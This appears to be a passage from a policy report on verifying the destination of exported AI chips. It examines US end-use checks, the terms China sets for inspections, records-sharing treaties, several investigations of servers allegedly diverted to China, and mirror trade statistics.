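The table shows which channels the United States has with each place.

| Channel | Taiwan | Singapore | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Agreement on crimes generally | Treaty on drug crimes only; other requests under Singapore's statute | Treaty on crimes generally | Agreement on crimes generally, with broad grounds for refusal |
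| Customs assistance | Yes | Yes | Apparently none | Yes |
| Police contacts | Direct contacts; Taiwan is outside Interpol | Interpol and an FBI office | Interpol and an FBI office | Interpol and an FBI office, but limited cooperation |
| End-use checks | Officer in Taipei | Officer in Singapore | Covered from Singapore | Two officers in Beijing; China must approve checks |

### End-use checks

An end-use check is the closest of these channels to what a verifier would do, because BIS can carry one out without suspecting anyone of a crime. A BIS analyst chooses a shipment using shipping records, licence files and intelligence, and an export control officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended. The analyst then recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer couldn't complete the check, unverified.

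The export control officer has no right to search a foreign company and relies on BIS's power to restrict the company's supplies. *BIS End-Use Checks*, by Diaz Trade Law, notes that a failed check also affects what the American exporter can ship. Nvidia or Dell therefore has a reason to urge a customer to cooperate. Our Singapore reseller might well show the officer the file it refused to show the verifier.

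The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of all the checks. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven such positions, or an average of nearly 150 checks per position, about three a week.

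The officer in Singapore also covers Malaysia and Australia. American officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, in June 2025, but one officer can't routinely make such visits in three countries. BIS has asked Congress for money to station 40 more officers abroad in fiscal year 2027, Mondaq reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving physical inspections for high-risk exports because they take so much labor. Video tours take less labor, but a smuggler could stage one or fake the footage.

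BIS could share the results of a check with a verifier under the same national-interest condition that applies to sharing its licence files. However, a company that expected BIS to share the results might show the officer less.

### The terms on which China admits inspectors

In April 2004, the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for end-use visits. Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) announced the understanding but did not publish its terms. According to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, China must approve each check, which must take place within 180 days. In other countries, American officers can generally check up to five years after shipment. The same article reports that a House committee wanted Commerce to renegotiate these terms or restrict exports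 further.

The 180-day limit is a serious problem for AI chips, which can run for years. A buyer in Hangzhou could install its H200s, show them to an inspector in the fourth month and resell them in the seventh, when American officers could no longer check that shipment. A former Commerce official also told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese ministry sometimes allowed only half a day for a visit.

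Before October 2022, China had not permitted an end-use check for more than two years, according to Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then introduced its 60-day deadlines for blocked checks and added 31 companies and other parties to the Unverified List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). In the following year, it completed more than 130 checks in China.

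The threat to Chinese companies' supplies probably helped secure access, but China also lifted its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway. Access seems to have lasted. David Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, told a House hearing in 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods, according to Lokmat Times.

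BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal years 2020–2024, about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
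| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

If Kurland is right, almost all the checks in 2021 and 2022 must have been in Hong Kong. The ratio of checks to exports also understates coverage, because BIS had little interest in most of these exports.

BIS didn't always follow up. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in its computer system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had failed to put the Chinese parties on its watch list. The system couldn't alert supervisors to overdue checks, and BIS managers learned of the problem from the audit. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. To avoid the same problem, a verifier would need to make sure that somebody enters the result of each visit in the ledger.

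The number of visits may matter less for AI chips than for other goods. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the American policy on H200s could let China buy just under a million of them, enough to fill about 125,000 servers with eight chips each. If buyers kept the servers in groups of 1,000, inspectors could see them all in about 125 visits, roughly as many as BIS made in China in the year after October 2022. But inspectors would have to return to check that the chips were still there, and the 180-day limit makes this difficult.

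The same policy partly avoids the problem by creating a record in the United States. H200s for China must pass through a US testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25% tariff. American customs should therefore have an import record of each shipment without needing China's help. The laboratory could also record serial numbers if BIS required it. Tang and Tran still consider end use very hard to verify once the chips are in China.

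### What supplier states already exchange

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment already work together in several groups, but none of these groups would get the verifier its sales file. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, members report only the export licences they refused for most listed dual-use goods, in summary form, twice a year. For a shorter list of sensitive goods, they also report totals of what they licensed or shipped to non-members. The commitment to report is political, not legal, and it doesn't cover invoices or serial numbers. Members treat what they exchange as confidential diplomatic communications, so they would have to change this practice to share it with an outside verifier.

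Wassenaar also has the wrong members for this purpose, since it includes Russia but not Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates or China. CSIS describes an informal "Wassenaar minus one" effort by some members to coordinate controls without Russia, but it deals with which goods to control, not the exchange of sales records.

Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on supply chains for AI, includes more of the relevant states. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Startmag also names the following:

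- **Europe:** the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden
- **Asia and the Middle East:** India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- **Latin America:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama

Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but is not a signatory. Malaysia is not among the states that Startmag names.

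Pax Silica does not oblige its signatories to exchange transfer records. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Singapore's signature gives the United States a good opportunity to ask for the reseller's file but does not entitle it to receive the file.

The American trade agreements that BIS mentions in its annual report go further, because they require partners to coordinate on export enforcement. That could include sharing records of a suspicious sale. But this cooperation would be between the partner and the United States, and the duty to coordinate doesn't clearly cover records of lawful sales.

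### A clause for routine requests

To serve the verifier, an agreement would have to let it request records without alleging a crime, as inspectors can under nuclear safeguards. It would also have to let parties pass on what they already hold. A clause could read:

> Each party shall obtain any transfer record held in its territory and give it to the verifier within 30 days of a request, whether or not the party suspects an offense. A party may also give the verifier any transfer record that it received from another party, even if the two parties have agreed to limit its use.

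Under the first sentence, the verifier would write to a named Singaporean agency, which would order the reseller to produce the file. Singapore would probably have to pass a law giving the agency this power. The second sentence would let the United States pass on a file it had obtained for a prosecution without asking Singapore again. The courts might still have to release it, and either country might want an exception for live investigations.

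Tax authorities already have a similar system. Article 26 of the OECD's model tax treaty requires a state to obtain information that is "foreseeably relevant" to the other state's taxes, even if it does not need the information for its own. The request does not have to involve a crime. Singapore used to collect such information only when it had a tax interest of its own, but it changed its law in 2009 under international pressure. The usual standard is to answer a request within 90 days or explain the delay.

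The negotiators shouldn't copy all of Article 26, however. It lets a state withhold trade secrets, and resellers would say that their customer lists qualify. The chip agreement could require disclosure but forbid the verifier to publish prices or customers' names. Article 26 also generally restricts information exchanged under it to tax purposes, so even a good tax treaty wouldn't let Singapore's tax office send the reseller's invoices to a chip verifier.

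The clause would apply only among parties to the agreement. If Malaysia stayed out, the verifier could still get the reseller's file from Singapore, but it could not require the Malaysian buyer to show that the 200 servers had arrived. Malaysia might have given the buyer's receiving log to American prosecutors under its treaty with the United States, but any limits that treaty places on use would still apply, and the prosecutors would need Malaysia's consent to share the log with the verifier.

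## What investigations of diverted chips obtained

Investigators in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan have looked for AI chips that may have gone to China unlawfully. They had police powers and could ask friendly governments for help, but a verifier cannot count on either advantage. They usually obtained the seller's records but seldom established publicly where the chips ended up. Most of the details below are allegations that no court has ruled on.

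### Singapore's 917 servers

Singapore's police began investigating after an anonymous tip. They carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. By November 2026 the case had grown to five people and six companies.

The main charges concern what buyers told their suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), three officers of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean companies, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth man allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that the lawyer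 for Aperia's chief executive has called the charges mistaken.

In November 2026 prosecutors also charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, with acquiring the proceeds of the alleged fraud. The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, and Shi faces one charge for each purchase.

The police brought 41 separate charges, so they must have had some record of every sale. They also linked about S$38 million of alleged proceeds to the purchase of a S$55 million house. The sellers and buyers were Singaporean companies, so the police could demand their documents. They could have found the end-user statements in Aperia's mailboxes without help from Dell's head office in Texas.

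Following the servers out of Singapore was much harder. Five days after the raids, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that "we have no visibility beyond our borders". The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records that Singapore had asked the United States for documents, because the suppliers had links there, and had asked Malaysia where the servers went next. The following day, Malaysia's trade minister told an interviewer that his country did not know where they were, according to Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025), a Hungarian news report.

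Malaysia may have had few records to check, because it introduced its special permit rule for American AI chips only in July 2025. Many of the servers that left before then may have no permit file. If the exporter filed a customs declaration, its accuracy would depend on the exporter.

Singaporean prosecutors can probably win their case without finding the servers. They have to prove that Aperia lied about being the end user, and its sale of the servers to Superphi and NJ Global Financial would be strong evidence of that. In March 2025 Shanmugam also suspected that customs documents contained false statements about the destination. But the fraud charges the police described in July 2026 are based on statements to suppliers, and those are easier to disprove from records inside Singapore.

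Even so, the case has been slow. In mid-2025 the court adjourned it until August to give the police more time to review evidence and possibly seek further responses, according to PC Gamer's *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China*, citing Reuters. The police were then investigating 22 people and companies. Shi was charged more than 20 months after the raids, and his next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

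A chip ledger also should not list the 917 servers in the Singapore case as 7,336 chips, at eight per server. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays Channel NewsAsia, puts the servers' total value at just over $100 million, or about $110,000 each. A server with eight H100s typically sold for at least twice that, so many of these machines probably held fewer or cheaper chips. The authorities do not claim that all of them contained Nvidia processors, although some press reports treat them as if they did. A verifier would need the manufacturers' build sheets to count the chips.

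### The American investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia. It signed contracts worth $13.3 billion for hardware that American law restricts from going to China, according to a Reuters figure in The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*. Contracts don't prove delivery, so the company may have received less. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government had announced charges against it by early December 2026.

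On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement on the investigation, which is still open. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed.
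- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **After the visit:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The investigators started with Nvidia, the record holder they could reach most easily. Nvidia is in California and must let BIS inspect its export records, so a request may have been enough. They were right to include indirect sales, because Nvidia's invoice may list only a server maker.

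The timeline shows that the power to request records worked quickly enough for inspectors to visit within weeks, but it shows little about what the records contained. The departments did not identify the chips or publish the results of the visit, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors had a list of serial numbers to check or whether the machines were there.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed also affected the investigation, because a company that has lost its supplier has less to gain from letting BIS inspect it. Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS's inspections anyway. The departments gave no reason for Nvidia's decision and did not say whether it came before the visit.

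On 1 December 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that prosecutors, who regard Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, had also sent it subpoenas. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*, some of the subpoenas were months old and others came in the weeks before the report. They covered both Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro's servers, and Nvidia complied.

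Prosecutors may have wanted more than sales records, such as emails about a customer. But if prosecutors used grand jury subpoenas after the switch from BIS, as is usual in criminal investigations, grand jury secrecy would make the results much harder for a verifier to use in a chip ledger than the records BIS requested in 2025.

Eighteen months passed between the records request and the joint statement. Senator Maria Cantwell complained in November that Commerce had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk. Prosecutors can reasonably take eighteen months to build a criminal case, but a buyer could move or resell a whole data center in that time.

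### What Singapore could not get from the United States

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 for suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. The ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed at the end-use check on 24 June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months without combining their files.

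The Singaporean police interviewed Huang on the day of the check and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they lacked enough evidence that she had made false declarations, and they returned her passport. They gave her a stern warning because they believed she had played down her role in the company, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Megaspeed and six people other than Huang remain under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The police can still demand documents from companies in Singapore, but they can't make these people come in and explain the documents.

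The ministry blamed the lack of evidence partly on other governments. Singapore asked American officials on 7 July 2025 to help get Super Micro to cooperate, and repeated its requests to the Justice Department and the FBI from September. It received only limited information or help, according to Berita Harian's *MHA*, a Malay-language report. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer or end user, so the request may have concerned other companies in Singapore's wider investigation.

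Singapore police could demand whatever Super Micro's office there held, but the records they wanted may well have been at the company's headquarters in California.

The Justice Department was also preparing its own case over Super Micro's servers, which it made public in March 2026. This may explain the limited help, since prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence before making arrests. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that when The Straits Times asked about cooperation, the FBI did not reply and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the Super Micro case. Senior Singaporean and US officials met in Washington in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking.

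Singapore's experience suggests that friendly states may not voluntarily fill the gaps in each other's records. The United States had good reason to want Singapore's investigation to succeed, yet Singapore was still complaining sixteen months after its first request for information about Super Micro. If negotiators included an exception for live criminal cases in an agreement, they could limit it to evidence such as messages and witness statements, so that basic sales records still reached the verifier on time.

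### Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia

The companies in Singapore's investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry is now investigating whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, sent any of its imported AI hardware abroad. After months of work, it has not determined whether this happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country.

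His statement could be true whether the chips are still in Malaysia or someone took them out without declaring them. The ministry can search its customs files for export declarations, but a smuggler is unlikely to have filed an accurate one. To show that the chips are still there, officials would have to visit the data centers with a list of serial numbers from the suppliers. Malaysia has full authority over the buildings, but most of the lists are in other countries. The ministry says it is working with officials in Singapore and the United States, which should make it easier to check the chips in the data centers against the lists.

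In early 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked but no AI chips, according to an unnamed senior official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China. The police did not confirm this account.

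Reuters found import records without any legal power to compel them. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that data from ImportGenius, a company that sells shipping records, showed the Megaspeed subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. A verifier could also buy such data, but the data can't replace a receiving log.

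Although the import records and the search suggest that chips went missing, the gap may have an innocent explanation. The newspaper describes the premises as an office, and Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta. It isn't clear whether the police searched the office, the rented space, or both. Failing to find chips would be serious at the data center named in the delivery papers but would mean little at an office.

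Megaspeed may produce a better record itself. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and assess its compliance with export law. It has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns. If the inventory includes serial numbers, investigators could compare it with the suppliers' sales lists and identify any missing chips. They would still need to inspect some machines, since Megaspeed is paying for the inventory.

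### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then allegedly went to a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, and from there to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

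The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and has described itself as a victim of deception.

The $2.5 billion figure is the total of Company-1's purchases, though reports often treat all of it as smuggled goods. Prosecutors put a specific value on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China. They allege that the scheme ran throughout the period of the purchases, so the share could be much higher, but nobody has published a figure for the rest.

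The number of chips is also uncertain. If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips, but an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the same announcement. Prosecutors can establish in an indictment that a crime took place using a dollar figure that would be far too vague for a chip ledger.

Investigators obtained an unusually broad set of evidence in the case against employees and associates linked to Supermicro. In announcing the charges, prosecutors mentioned purchase orders, end-user documents, encrypted messages, photographs from a company audit and surveillance footage from a warehouse, but they did not explain how they had obtained the messages or the footage. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that payments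 passed through banks in New York. American prosecutors could therefore demand payment records without asking another government.

Super Micro's compliance team had become suspicious earlier, put some shipments on hold and begun audits, but the defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and interfered with the audits. In August 2025, after the real servers had left for China, Company-1 showed the auditors non-working replicas. Some of the same replicas were allegedly in place for Commerce Department inspectors in December.

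The allegations are a serious problem for a verifier that relies on suppliers to track their customers. A buyer's end-user statement is weak evidence, which a supplier's audit report would normally strengthen. But if the supplier's executives are helping the buyer, both documents can be false, so agreement between them proves very little. An inspector who compares labels with a list may also be comparing two false records. A more reliable inspection would include switching on a random sample of servers, reading the chips' electronic serial numbers, and checking them against Nvidia's records.

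Prosecutors announced the charges about three months after the planned December inspection, though the investigation may have started much earlier. In them, prosecutors refer to customers and shipping locations in China but do not name the customers. Investigators have not disclosed which data centers received the servers. They may not know, and Chinese law makes it hard for anyone in China to tell them.

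### Exporters inside the United States

American investigators have an easier job when the exporter is American and ships the chips from a US warehouse. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting AI chips to China without a licence. Export records showed more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

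The shipping records alone showed apparently ordinary exports to Southeast Asia, and the payment records alone showed only that a Chinese company was buying something. Together they gave investigators good reason to suspect that the freight companies were not the real customers. The US government already held the export filings and could obtain the payment records within the United States. Payment records would help a verifier in the same way, but under most proposals for a chip ledger, the verifier would struggle to get even invoices from companies.

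In another case, in Texas, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, about five months after the last shipments. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers, and had received more than $50 million from China. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Seized chips are the most reliable entries in a ledger, because officials can read their serial numbers and know where the chips are.

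### Seventy-four servers in Keelung

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 over 74 AI servers. The charges were breach of trust and forgery, because sending AI chips to China without permission was not itself a crime in Taiwan.

Under Taiwanese law, breach of trust means betraying the interests of someone whose business you manage. Forgery concerns the false documents. To prove these offenses, prosecutors mainly need a company's internal papers, which they can demand in Taiwan. They don't need a receiving log from China, which would be hard to get. At eight chips per server, the case would involve at most 592 chips.

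If the economics ministry carries out its plan to restrict AI servers, prosecutors in later cases could charge the export itself, but they would have to prove that the servers went to China or were on their way there. That requirement would make their files more useful to a verifier, though it might make some cases harder to win.

### TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor

The investigation of the TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B worked backward from a chip, whereas investigators in the other cases started with a sale and tried to find the chips. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, reportedly found the TSMC die in October 2024. TSMC stopped shipping to the customer it suspected.

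Press reports identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, which cut it off from most American technology without a trial.

A foundry is well placed to identify a die it made because it keeps the design. TSMC could compare the die from the Huawei processor with its customers' designs, then use its production lots and delivery notes to work out how many it had shipped, all without Huawei's cooperation. There is no public sign that a government had to order TSMC to come forward, although the threat of penalties gave it a strong reason to.

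The missing records cover dealings between Sophgo and Huawei. Both companies are in China and would need official approval to give their contracts to a foreign investigator. TSMC's delivery notes can show the maximum number of dies Huawei could have received through Sophgo, but not how many it put into processors or kept in storage. A year and a half after the discovery, TSMC was still dealing with requests for documents.

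### Where the trails stopped

The last column of the table gives the point at which the public evidence ends. Investigators may have more in their files.

| Case | Main records or evidence | How investigators got them | Time | Where the trail stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's 917 servers | Sales records and end-user statements of Singaporean companies | Police powers in a fraud case | Over 20 months from raids to latest charges | Malaysia |
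| Megaspeed, United States | Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales | BIS request, later subpoenas | 18 months from request to joint statement; no charges | Results unpublished |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Interview with Huang; limited information from abroad | Police and customs powers; requests to other states | A year to a decision on Huang; company still under investigation | Malaysia |
| Speedmatrix, Malaysia | No findings published | Trade ministry inquiry with customs | Months, and still open | Malaysia |
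| Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary | Unused racks, no chips, according to one official | Police search at the FBI's request | Early 2026 | Indonesia |
| Super Micro servers | Orders, messages, audit photographs and footage | FBI and Commerce investigation; exact powers not public | About three months from planned inspection to charges | Unnamed customers in China |
| ALX Solutions | Export filings and payments | Government files and financial records | Charges in August 2025 | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia |
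| Hao Global | Shipping papers, payments and seized goods | Criminal investigation in the United States | About five months from last shipments to guilty plea | Seized goods found; buyers in China |
| Keelung's 74 servers | Company papers and allegedly forged documents | Taiwanese criminal investigation | Indictment in August 2026 | Destination not part of the charges |
| TSMC's dies | The die itself and TSMC's production records | Private analysis, then TSMC's own report | TSMC still cooperating after 18 months | Between Sophgo and Huawei |

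Investigators learned the most from records held in their own country. Singapore could reconstruct 41 local purchases but not where the servers went next. Malaysia had authority over the buildings but did not know what had left them. The United States got further than other governments because Nvidia, Super Micro and the New York banks were all under its jurisdiction. Even then, the public evidence usually ends at or before the Chinese border.

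The charges also affect what investigators look for. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan can convict somebody by proving a lie to a supplier or a betrayal of an employer, so they may never have to find the chips. A verifier would have to keep searching for the chips after the trial, or have the power from the start to demand serial numbers and receiving logs whether or not there was a crime.

### Diversion that nobody detected

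The joint statement of November 2026 reports that six American investigations of chip smuggling led to charges against 17 people. These figures can't show how common smuggling is, because an investigation starts only when someone detects a diversion. Agents may have caught most of the smugglers or hardly any. Singapore's server case began with an anonymous tip, and TSMC's began because a company happened to take apart the processor involved.

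More cases don't necessarily mean more smuggling, either. Commerce says in the same statement that penalties for export violations have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, which is better evidence of tougher enforcement than of a change in smuggling. A country with no prosecutions may have little smuggling, or it may have no offense that covers it. The lack of a well-known case in Thailand is weak evidence about smuggling there, because Thai export law is so hard to apply to commercial AI servers.

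The detected cases are probably also unusual. A buyer that orders billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts attention, as does one that pays from a Chinese account for goods supposedly going to Malaysia. A smaller buyer with a real data center and consistent paperwork could divert a few servers at a time for years without anyone opening an investigation.

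## What trade statistics and estimates show

A verifier that can't compel anyone can still use published trade statistics, company accounts and researchers' estimates, which give a fair idea of how much AI hardware each country has received. The research organization Epoch AI built a tool that works mainly from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Public sources are much worse for finding hidden chips, because customs statistics record only what traders declare.

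### Two records of the same shipment

Mirror statistics compare the exporting country's record of a trade with the importing country's. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 51,000 to 85,000 AI chips, at $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight chips.

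The mismatch is in the direction that smuggling would produce. An exporter in Malaysia without a permit has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, but the buyer in Shenzhen has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since China doesn't criminalize selling chips that the United States restricts. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components. If those servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components and China an import of servers.

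But mirror statistics often disagree even when both countries report honestly. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporters usually don't. That difference can't explain much here, because even a 10% markup on $0.6 billion is only $60 million. Shipping delays can't explain much either. Servers that left Malaysia in the last days of 2023 would appear only in China's figures for the period, but a few days of shipments should be small compared with two years of trade.

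A more serious problem is that the two countries may define a shipment's origin and destination differently. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Malaysia does make AI servers, and Fortune (2025) describes a Malaysian company, NationGate, as the only one in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's processors into them. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shenzhen, Malaysia correctly records an export to Hong Kong and China correctly records an import from Malaysia. A verifier could test this explanation without compelling anyone to hand over records, because Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin.

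The same rule can hide smuggling, because a server built in Taiwan should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese even if it spent six months in Johor on the way. The $3.2 billion may therefore include lawful Malaysian servers and leave out diverted Taiwanese ones.

There are other innocent causes:

- Countries commonly leave goods in transit out of their trade statistics, so a server that only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur may not count as a Malaysian export.
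- The exporter and the importer may honestly choose different tariff codes for the same machine.
- A chip can cross a border more than once for testing before it reaches a customer, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes, and each trip adds to the totals.

The mismatch in the trade statistics is large enough that it would justify asking Malaysian customs for the underlying declarations, but it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled. The "servers" category also includes machines with no AI chips, and until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with American rules.

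### What the tariff codes include

Most countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, none of which covers only AI chips. Heading 8471 covers computers, from laptops to AI servers, with 8471.50 for processing units and 8471.80 for other units. Parts such as circuit boards go under 8473.30. Bare processors, including those for phones and cars, go under 8542.31. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 to approximate trade in AI chips and 8471.80 to approximate trade in servers. On that basis, the world imported $304 billion of chips and $35 billion of servers in 2023. Most of the $304 billion must be processors other than AI chips, since Nvidia's entire revenue in its fiscal year 2024 was about $61 billion.

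The choice of codes affects even simple comparisons. Tom's Hardware, citing Taiwanese trade data, reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research company, puts the March 2025 figure 28% higher, at $2.40 billion, presumably because it counted different goods. Its total for January to April 2025 is $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

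Those figures come only from Taiwan. A verifier would need to compare them with Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan under the same codes. A perfect match would show that the machines arrived in Malaysia but not whether they stayed. The increase has innocent explanations, since Malaysia was building data centers and buyers were rushing to buy before an American rule due that May.

A fall in these figures would be just as hard to interpret. After the American rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). That pause should reduce Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in December whether or not smuggling declines.

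BACI, a widely used international trade database, has no separate entry for Taiwan. World Trade Atlas explains that Taiwan's trade appears under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). BACI also reconciles what exporters and importers report into a single figure, which removes the mismatches that a verifier is looking for. A verifier would need the original figures from each country, including Taiwan.

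### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices, and that less than 2% of its revenue came from products shipped there. Two percent would be about $2.6 billion, so Nvidia must have sent at least $21 billion worth of the products elsewhere. Singapore has little room for data centers, and some commentators took the size of the billings as a sign of smuggling. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that deliveries to Singapore were below 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

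The size of Nvidia's invoices to Singapore is poor evidence of whether chips were diverted. An American cloud company might pay through its Singapore office for servers that it installs in Japan, and Nvidia did not publish where the $21 billion worth of products went. Customs statistics don't show whether chips were diverted either, because servers shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia don't appear in Singapore's trade figures, and the published totals don't name the buyer.

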